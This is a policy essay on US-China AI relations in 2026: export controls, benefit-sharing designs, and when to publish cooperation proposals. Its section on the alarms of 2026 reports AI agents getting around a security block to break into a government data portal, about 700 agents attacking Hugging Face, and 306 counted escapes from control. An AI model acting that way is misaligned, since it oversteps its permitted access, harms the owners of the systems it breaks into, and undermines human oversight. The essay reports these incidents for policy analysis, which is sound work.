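A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Commerce considers likely smuggling routes. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, so a Malaysian company building a data centre at home needs a licence for its chips that an American-owned company there would not. Commerce has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in its export system.

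Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the rule was driven by the controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

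China's foreign ministry replied on 17 November. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, also complained of "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that Washington was applying US law to trade between China and other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Both ministries accused Washington of departing from what the two presidents had agreed.

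The complaint about jurisdiction is stronger than Beijing's usual objection to export controls, since the rule governs a service that a foreign company sells to a foreign customer. Despite the dispute, President Xi and President Trump discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026).

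The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described plans for an AI alert channel with China only six days earlier. If the Treasury offered China shared computing power, Chinese officials would have good reason to ask how long the offer would last.

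### Schemes for sharing the gains

The best-known plan for linking benefits to limits is Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after Atoms for Peace. It proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating their own most advanced AI to protect the public, sharing the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and using export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments.

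A government could easily adopt the export controls in O'Keefe's plan, skip the regulation, and replace the sharing with sales. American policy in 2026 looks a lot like this, although nobody has shown that his plan influenced it, and the main chip controls on China date from two years before he published it. A drafter could guard against such selective adoption by making the export controls lapse whenever a member fails to regulate its own companies. A legislature could remove that condition, but would have to do so in public.

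*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), a GovAI report by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, treats benefit-sharing broadly, including the resources that go into AI, such as computing power, as well as access to finished systems and the money they earn. Supporters may want to reduce poverty, help poorer countries make their own technological choices, or win partners, and these aims call for different designs. A country that wants control over its technology may prefer its own modest data centre to free use of a better model hosted abroad, while a government looking for partners may prefer to offer access that it can cut off.

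Sharing money is the least dangerous of the three. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits, for example those above 1 per cent of the world's economic output. That threshold would now be more than $1 trillion a year. Receiving cash doesn't teach anyone how to train a model, and a company that made the promise alone would harm only its shareholders. But poor countries would receive nothing until a company earned such profits, and a government could press its companies to send the money only to friendly countries.

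### Rival offers in 2026

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government selects some to support with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The order's stated aims include spreading American standards and making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Commerce launched the programme that October by asking for public comments. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, American officials added a "Tech Corps" of Peace Corps volunteers to help partner countries use the technology.

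The programme promotes sales and gives little away. It also has to coexist with the licensing rule. The November 2026 press release announced both a commitment to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology and new obstacles for five countries that had been buying it.

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). The members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. WAICO is outside the United Nations system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful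 of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

The most concrete offer so far is Xi's promise to give developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. If China divided them evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries at the UN, each would get only seven or eight a year. Xi also offered to work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, and criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

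Both programmes use benefits to gain influence, a mild form of the bloc-building route to capture. Neither openly requires members or customers to reject the other, and third countries have not divided neatly between them. Indonesia and Brazil joined WAICO while their companies were importing American chips. Both countries are also among the five that need new licences, though Commerce gave smuggling as its reason. Washington and Beijing would probably have made similar offers without any papers on benefit-sharing, because governments have long sold technology and trained foreign officials to win friends.

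### When rival offers help the recipients

Competition helps a country most before it signs anything. Suppose a health ministry wants an AI system to read X-rays, and an American and a Chinese supplier each offer one for $10 million a year. The ministry can use each offer to bargain with the other supplier for a lower price, better training or coverage of hospitals in more regions.

Five years later, the ministry's records, software and staff all fit the American system, and moving to the Chinese one would cost $30 million. The American supplier could now raise its total charges by almost that much before the ministry would be better off leaving. The US government could instead ask for a political favour, such as a vote in an international body. Competition protects the ministry only to the extent that leaving is cheap. A sudden withdrawal of the service would be worse than a price rise,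 because the ministry would have to pay for the move and do without the service in the meantime.

Training places create less dependence, since a doctor or engineer who has learned to use AI keeps the skill whatever happens to the sponsor. Chips that a country owns fall in between, because they keep working if relations worsen but need spare parts, software updates and replacements. The November rule also extends American control over some uses of them.

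Rival suppliers may also drop safety conditions to win customers, as the history of nuclear exports shows. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil a complete set of nuclear technology, including plants for enriching uranium and separating plutonium, which Washington had been unwilling to supply. Each supplier could reason that a refusal would only send the customer elsewhere. That year the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and several others began meeting in London to agree on minimum conditions for nuclear sales, and they published their guidelines in 1978. The guidelines didn't stop all dangerous sales, but Cold War rivals had agreed on limits to what they would offer while still competing for reactor orders.

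For AI, the riskiest thing to offer is probably the weights of a powerful model, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has them can run copies, remove the safety training and pass them on. The November rule formally dropped a Biden-era licence requirement for exporting some weights, which officials had never enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Unconditional access to large amounts of computing power comes next, because the recipient decides how to use it. A hosted service that reads X-rays or forecasts crop disease is much harder to misuse, because the supplier keeps the model and can limit it to that purpose.

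### A benefit clause for one bloc or two

The reciprocal location clause protected the rival by doing nothing until both states had acted. A benefit clause shouldn't work that way, because poor countries would then wait for Washington and Beijing to agree. It should start as soon as one bloc adopts it, and its conditions should protect the recipients from the supplier. One version might read:

> A participating state will offer hosted AI services for health, farming, education and disaster warning to every country below an agreed income level, whatever its alliances. A recipient may accept help from any other state, and need not buy the supplier's chips or support it in international bodies. Before a service begins, the supplier will deposit two years of the service's cost with an independent trustee. It will give two years' notice before ending a service, and if it stops sooner, the trustee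 will use the deposit to pay for a replacement. Recipients will keep their data in a form that other suppliers can use. The supplier will test each service for dangerous abilities and publish the results, and will not transfer model weights or unrestricted computing power under this clause. The supplier may suspend a user at once for work on weapons or cyberattacks, and an arbitrator acceptable to both sides will review the suspension within 30 days. States that adopt this clause will agree on common safety tests.

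In the health ministry example, the deposit would be $20 million, which would pay for another system while the ministry moved. It wouldn't cover the $30 million cost of moving, but an open data format should reduce that cost.

| What happens | Effect on recipients | Effect on the rival bloc |
|---|---|---|
| One bloc adopts the clause | They get the services and can still accept the rival's help | It loses some influence but no capability |
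| Both blocs adopt it | They choose between suppliers that apply the same tests | It competes on quality instead of lax conditions |
| The supplier leaves without notice | The deposit pays for up to two years elsewhere | It may gain customers |
| A legislature deletes the deposit and the freedom to accept other help | They get ordinary tied aid, much like what is on offer now | It faces a competitor with subsidised exports |

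Recipients would lose a lot if the protections were deleted, but they would be about as well off as they are today. The clause also avoids most of the conflict with the November rule. Some embargoed countries, such as Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, are very poor, and an American supplier could serve a hospital there with far fewer than 330 advanced chips. Other sanctions might still interfere.

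Some governments would refuse these terms because they get less influence for their money when recipients are free to deal with a rival. A finance ministry would also dislike putting two years of costs in a trust. A bloc might still accept the terms to stand out from a competitor that attaches conditions to its offers, particularly if the bloc has recently cut off customers and needs to win back their confidence. Starting with one cheap service, such as flood warnings, would keep the deposit small.

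Recipients could also misuse the services at home. A government might use a language tool meant for schools to monitor its critics. The clause forbids only work on weapons and cyberattacks, because Washington and Beijing would be unlikely to agree on what counts as unacceptable surveillance. A supplier could reduce this risk by limiting each service to its intended purpose and refusing to build anything that identifies individuals.

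The clause doesn't secure any limits on AI beyond those rules of use. Drafters who want further limits could offer extra computing power to countries that accept inspections of their data centres. They should wait to make that offer until both blocs have adopted the clause and the inspections apply to both, since a single bloc that offered computing power in return for inspections would be rewarding countries for taking its side.

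## Holding proposals in reserve or publishing them early

Drafters can publish a clause like the one on hosted AI services at any time, because a bloc that adopted it alone would take nothing from its rival. They face a harder choice with a plan that one side could use against the other. They can publish it now or hold it until some shock makes governments willing to listen.

### Why officials reach for old ideas

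The usual argument for publishing early comes from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon carried out 247 interviews in Washington in the late 1970s, mostly with people who worked on health and transport, to find out why officials took up some ideas and ignored others. He described three more or less separate "streams". The problem stream contains whatever officials feel they must act on, and a disaster or bad figures can change it suddenly. The policy stream contains the proposals that specialists have been writing and criticising for years. The politics stream contains elections, lobbying and the public mood. A policy window opens when a problem becomes urgent or the politics change, and it often closes within months.

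Hardly anyone can write a workable plan in the time a policy window is open, so officials tend to take one that specialists already know. Kingdon thought people often needed years to get used to an idea, a process he called softening up. He also thought somebody had to connect the plan to the problem when the window opened, and he called such people policy entrepreneurs.

In one of his examples, supporters of federal money for city buses and railways first promoted it as a cure for traffic jams, later as a way to reduce pollution, and after the oil crisis as a way to save fuel. This should worry anyone who drafts cooperation proposals, because a proposal written for one purpose can be reused for another. A location check for AI chips, for example, can be used to verify a treaty or to catch smugglers.

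### What followed earlier disasters

The Moscow–Washington hotline fits Kingdon's account well. Jess Gorkin, the editor of Parade magazine, began campaigning for one in 1960, and the United States included direct communications in a disarmament proposal in April 1962. Neither effort made much progress. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, Washington needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The two governments signed a hotline agreement the following June.

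Ben Norman looked for a wider pattern in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics. He asked when disasters and alarming discoveries had led to international agreements, and found that five conditions seemed to help:

- an institution that could bring states together and draft a treaty
- a clear cause
- harm that crossed borders
- governments whose interests pointed the same way
- a solution that was ready to use

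The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 met few of them. It released very little radiation and did no noticeable harm abroad. Other governments sent observers and changed their own rules, but no treaty followed. The American nuclear industry did set up a body to inspect its own plants, and nuclear operators around the world copied it after the Chernobyl disaster.

The Chernobyl accident spread radiation across much of Europe in April 1986. Within five months, states had concluded two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them deal with it. Norman gives much of the credit to the IAEA, which already had the Soviet Union as a member and employed both nuclear experts and treaty lawyers. Its experts had also written voluntary guidelines on both subjects after Three Mile Island, which the agency published in 1984 and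 1985, so it had a text to work from. The accident made governments willing to accept such rules as binding.

The ozone treaty took longer. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and the chemical industry fought regulation for a decade. By the time scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the UN's environment programme had a forum for negotiations and the chemical company DuPont saw a profit in substitutes. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, starting with limited cuts that its members could tighten later.

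COVID-19 did far more damage than any of these events but produced a weaker agreement. States took more than three years to negotiate the WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025. It has no enforcement powers, left the sharing of pathogen samples unsettled and does not include the United States. Norman points to rivalry between the United States and China and to the dispute over where the virus came from.

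Norman describes these findings as a rough map. They can't isolate the effect of having a plan ready, because Chernobyl and the ozone hole also met most of the other conditions. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan, though the 1986 conventions had left less to agree on. AI does badly on Norman's list of conditions. No institution has the standing that the IAEA had in 1986, and investigators may struggle to say whether a model, its developer or a user caused an accident. He therefore recommends small policies that governments can adopt after small incidents.

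### First explanations and outside critics

Publishing a plan early also puts an explanation on record before an accident happens. In experiments on television news in the 1980s, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that viewers who saw a report about one poor person tended to hold the poor responsible for their poverty, while viewers who saw poverty presented as a national trend were more likely to blame society. Coverage of an AI accident could have a similar effect. If reporters present the accident as one company's mistake, the natural response is a fine, but if they present it as a rival state's recklessness, the response may be tighter export controls. Someone who published a plan a year earlier can offer a third explanation on the day of the accident.

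Planners allow three days for this, a rule of thumb that nobody has tested on treaties. But first explanations can last for years, as they did after the 2001 anthrax attacks.

Publication also exposes mistakes, such as the "denatured" reactor fuel in the American plan of March 1946. If the consultants had held back their report until a crisis, negotiators might have based a treaty on the mistake.

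### A treaty text in public

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, acted on this reasoning in November 2025 by publishing *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a complete draft treaty with commentary. The institute did not expect anyone to adopt it soon, but wanted leaders to have measures ready when they decided to act. It also thought delay would make monitoring harder as chips spread and their supply chain became less concentrated.

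Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training any new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any collection of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. The draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The institute admits that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the arrangement creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule.

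Because the draft's thresholds are public, anyone can check how quickly they become outdated. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that pace held, matching R1 would take about 10²⁴ calculations by May 2026, two halvings later. The draft lets its members change the thresholds, but at that pace they would have to do so often.

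A government that wanted only an advantage could still find useful material in the draft. It describes how to find hidden chips by tracing supply chains, watching power consumption and encouraging whistleblowers, and an export-control office could use all of these methods against a rival. A ban on dangerous research has to describe the research, which also shows readers what is worth trying. There is no public sign that either government has used any part of the draft, and the Chip Security Act predates it by six months.

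### Reasons to wait

Publishing a plan early gives its opponents time to attack it. The chemical industry used its ten years well, whereas lobbyists would have only days to fight a plan first published during a crisis. But the same decade also gave scientists time to improve their evidence and diplomats time to build a forum, and the resulting treaty was strong.

A plan can also lose support because of who proposed it. In an experiment late in the Cold War, the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues asked Americans about a proposal for deep nuclear cuts by both superpowers. When the researchers attributed it to President Reagan, 90 per cent of respondents thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. That fell to 80 per cent when they attributed it to unnamed analysts and to 44 per cent when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev. A public plan from a Washington think tank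 would presumably meet similar distrust in Beijing. Keeping the plan secret only postpones this problem, because it will still be an American plan when it is released.

Warnings can also show people what is worth racing for. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes this kind of danger among other risks that arise when true information spreads. It distinguishes the hazards of specific data, such as the genome of a deadly virus, from those of a general idea, which can be enough to start a capable person working on it. It also describes attention hazards, in which drawing attention to something makes it more dangerous even though people could already have known about it.

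In a cooperation proposal, the blueprint of a chip that destroys itself on command is a data hazard. The claim that the first state to build AGI will dominate the others is mostly an attention hazard, since any minister could read it in a newspaper but might act only when a respected scientist repeats it in a hearing. One more general warning probably adds little to this hazard by now, but a specific claim, such as that one research method is close to producing self-improving AI, could still add a lot.

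Keeping an idea in reserve works only if everyone who has had the idea stays quiet. Suppose ten institutes have each thought of the same plan, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It gives the institutes a reason to consult one another. It also reduces the harm to weigh against publishing a careful version first, because the expected-value rule for publishing includes only harm that would not have happened anyway.

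### Bohr's private approach, 1944

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined the Allied bomb project late in 1943. He expected the bomb to lead to an arms race, and wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union that the project existed, but no technical details, before the weapon was ready. He thought openness would build trust only while the Allies still had something to reveal.

Wartime secrecy made publication impossible, so Bohr worked through private contacts. Felix Frankfurter, a US Supreme Court justice, raised Bohr's idea with Roosevelt early in 1944. Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May lasted about half an hour and went badly. Roosevelt was much friendlier in August. But when the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park in September, they rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb and called for an inquiry into whether Bohr was leaking secrets to the Russians.

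Soviet intelligence already knew about the Manhattan Project from its spies, so secrecy hid little from the Soviet Union. But it kept Niels Bohr's argument for international openness from Western officials and scientists who might have supported it. Bohr published the argument as an open letter to the United Nations in June 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test and about two weeks before the Korean War began.

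No government captured Bohr's proposal, and very little came of it, although some of his thinking reached the 1946 consultants through Oppenheimer. The case is limited evidence about holding proposals in reserve, because he was never free to publish. It is better evidence that a private approach to leaders can be fragile, since his depended on two men and one of them dismissed it within half an hour.

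### Missile defence at the Pugwash conferences

The Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957. At a meeting in Udaipur, India, early in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. Many Soviet participants found this strange, since defending a city seemed plainly good to them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still saw missile defence that way when he met President Johnson in 1967.

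Scientists from the two countries kept meeting, and the argument also went on in public. In 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe published a technical criticism of missile defence in *Scientific American*. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 then limited each country to two defended sites, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits these contacts with helping to change minds in Moscow. Both governments also had other reasons to want the treaty. The Soviet system around Moscow was expensive and of doubtful use, the US Senate came within a vote of blocking the American one in 1969, and Washington wanted limits on Soviet offensive missiles in return. The scientists probably made the argument familiar, and costs and politics made it attractive.

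The idea was also unusually safe to share with a rival. If only one government had believed it, that government would have built fewer defences, and the other would have lost nothing. This isn't true of a chip meter or a method for drawing out a model's full abilities.

### Courses between silence and publication

A track II dialogue, in which experts from rival states talk unofficially, lets both sides see an idea at the same moment. The Cold War experiment suggests that this removes much of the suspicion a proposal meets when it comes from one country, since a proposal from neutral analysts lost only 10 points of support. The International Dialogues on AI Safety work roughly this way. Chinese and Western scientists talk in private and then publish a short statement. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 listed things that no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval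 or helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

Both governments may hear what their scientists heard, so neither gains much from the preview. But a participant who depends on official approval can't easily criticise official policy, and third countries have reason to dislike plans that two powers work out between themselves.

The Beijing statement also sets out principles without engineering details or treaty clauses that a legislature could copy. An institute could do the same with a larger plan by publishing the limits, the rule of reciprocity and the names of the parties while withholding the methods for finding hidden chips. The withheld methods would get less criticism and might contain another mistake like the one about denatured fuel. The institute could reduce this risk by asking reviewers from both states to read them in confidence.

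A plan can also answer its expected misuses in advance. One for location checks might include this paragraph:

> These checks should begin in both states on the same day. The undersigned will oppose any law that applies them only to exported chips, because such a law would make the other state less likely to accept them.

Psychologists have some evidence that warning people about a misleading argument helps them resist it. In a 2022 study, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed YouTube users short videos about manipulation techniques and found that viewers became about 5 per cent better at recognising them. The effect is small, and congressional staff are not much like YouTube viewers. The plan's paragraph against the one-sided law could still help a senator who opposes that law, because it would put the plan's own sponsors on record against it. But several AI safety groups support tracking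 exported chips, and they could not sign the paragraph without abandoning that position.

### The alarms of 2026

The events of 2026 offer a rough test, because several alarming incidents occurred close together while the United States and China were already talking. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to the state broadcaster CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点* (2026). The competitive motives were public. That month, Bessent said he did not think the talks would happen if China were leading, and that American practices and values would go into the rules before Washington rolled them out to the world, as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported. In July, Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, described former officials defending the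 talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They were trying to persuade sceptics in Washington, but the article was also available to officials in Beijing.

In June, an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, hit a security block while collecting Australian health data and broke into a government institute's data portal. OpenAI apologised in September. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the testing organisation METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part. A British institute counted 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July, according to Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026).

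Another mistake could have caused a military clash. That spring, American intelligence analysts used a chatbot to produce a report that wrongly described a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. CNN reported this on 18 September, and two days later Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng began talks in New York that covered AI.

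Huxiu presents the ship as the direct cause of the agreement, but its main evidence is that the agreement came later. Neither government has linked the two, and the leaders had agreed to talks in May. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that the leaders had also agreed in principle on an incident channel by then. The idea therefore predates the summer's events, though they may have added urgency.

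### Calls to slow down

Meanwhile, others were asking for much more. In July, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" circulated the idea of slowing AI development, and in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI to develop at a measured pace. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that Trump and Xi seemed uninterested in a slowdown and perhaps even hostile to it. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

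Here the problem was urgent and the policy stream contained several plans, including the draft superintelligence agreement, which had been public for ten months. But in the politics stream, two presidents did not want to slow down, so a plan kept in reserve would have got no further.

The companies tried again on 30 November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he also asked Congress to let the government halt dangerous models, and to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their newest models to train later ones. His plan would also require companies to report serious incidents and admit outside evaluators, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits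 on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

In the same essay, Amodei endorsed three bills that would tighten export controls, including the one on chip tracking. An American legislator could find it sensible to combine export controls with a slowdown, since slowing down is less of a disadvantage if the rival is short of chips. A Chinese official would see a proposal in which China loses access to chips in exchange for an American pause of a few weeks.

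Chinese experts responded within days at a forum in Hong Kong. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reported that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said development mattered most. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting powerful people with interests at stake set the pace. But he also suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Mandatory reporting is also part of Amodei's plan. Gong's objection concerned who was proposing the slowdown, but Gao's would apply whoever proposed it, and Trump shares much of Gao's view. The source of a plan evidently matters, but it doesn't explain why both governments reject this one.

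### What the governments took up

The September summit produced two modest results, a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that American officials had announced plans for the channel before the leaders met. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reports, while the Chinese side calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

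The content of the channel was harder to settle. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not agreed who decides when an incident is serious enough to report, and that China insisted on reciprocity so that Washington couldn't define the threshold alone. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Rudd, however, understood that the channel was already running.

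Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The idea extends a pledge Xi made with President Biden in November 2024 that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese experts had discussed that subject in unofficial dialogues for years. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

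| Earlier idea | What happened in 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A hotline like the one of 1963 | The two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents | A definition of an incident and a procedure after an alert |
| Human control over nuclear weapons, 2024 | Bessent reported an understanding on major military actions | A written text and any way to check it |
| Exchanging safety tests | Bessent expected the dialogue to cover it | A published result |
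| Slowing the most advanced AI | Both governments declined; Anthropic delayed one model | Any limit on a state |
| Tracking chips to verify an agreement | Congress moved to require it for exported chips | Chinese access and chips on American soil |

The ideas that the two governments adopted together were old, simple and cheap to carry out, and none of them required inspections. They would also be nearly harmless if only one side used them. A state that kept humans in charge of its own weapons would not endanger its rival by doing so, and one that reported its own accidents would give its rival useful warnings. One government went ahead alone with chip tracking, the idea with the most obvious competitive use. This pattern doesn't prove that early publication helped, because the governments could have thought of an idea like a hotline without research papers.

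The dialogue survived the quarrel over rented chips, and on 24 November China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium and other minerals, as The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports. It may have helped that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had kept chip controls off the agenda in September. The two governments set the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but no account of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December. The presidents plan to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Florida.

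The American and Chinese armed forces have separate channels, which are also moving slowly. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists a meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and another on unsafe encounters at sea later that month. A memorandum on preventing military accidents is still unfinished because American officials disagree about it.

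The vague incident channel is an obvious place for a published text. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri used a Chinese newspaper column to propose that the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. Somebody could do the same for incidents. An invented clause might read:

> Each state will notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system developed on its territory has entered, or tried to enter, a computer system in the other state without permission. The notice will name the developer and say whether the system is still running.

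A state that adopted this clause alone would embarrass some of its companies but give away no technology. The clause would have covered neither of the summer's best-known break-ins, because one target was Australian and the other an American company. A broader clause would require each government to report accidents that never reached the other's territory. Those reports would be the most useful, but they would also reveal the most to a rival about how well a country's leading developers control their systems.
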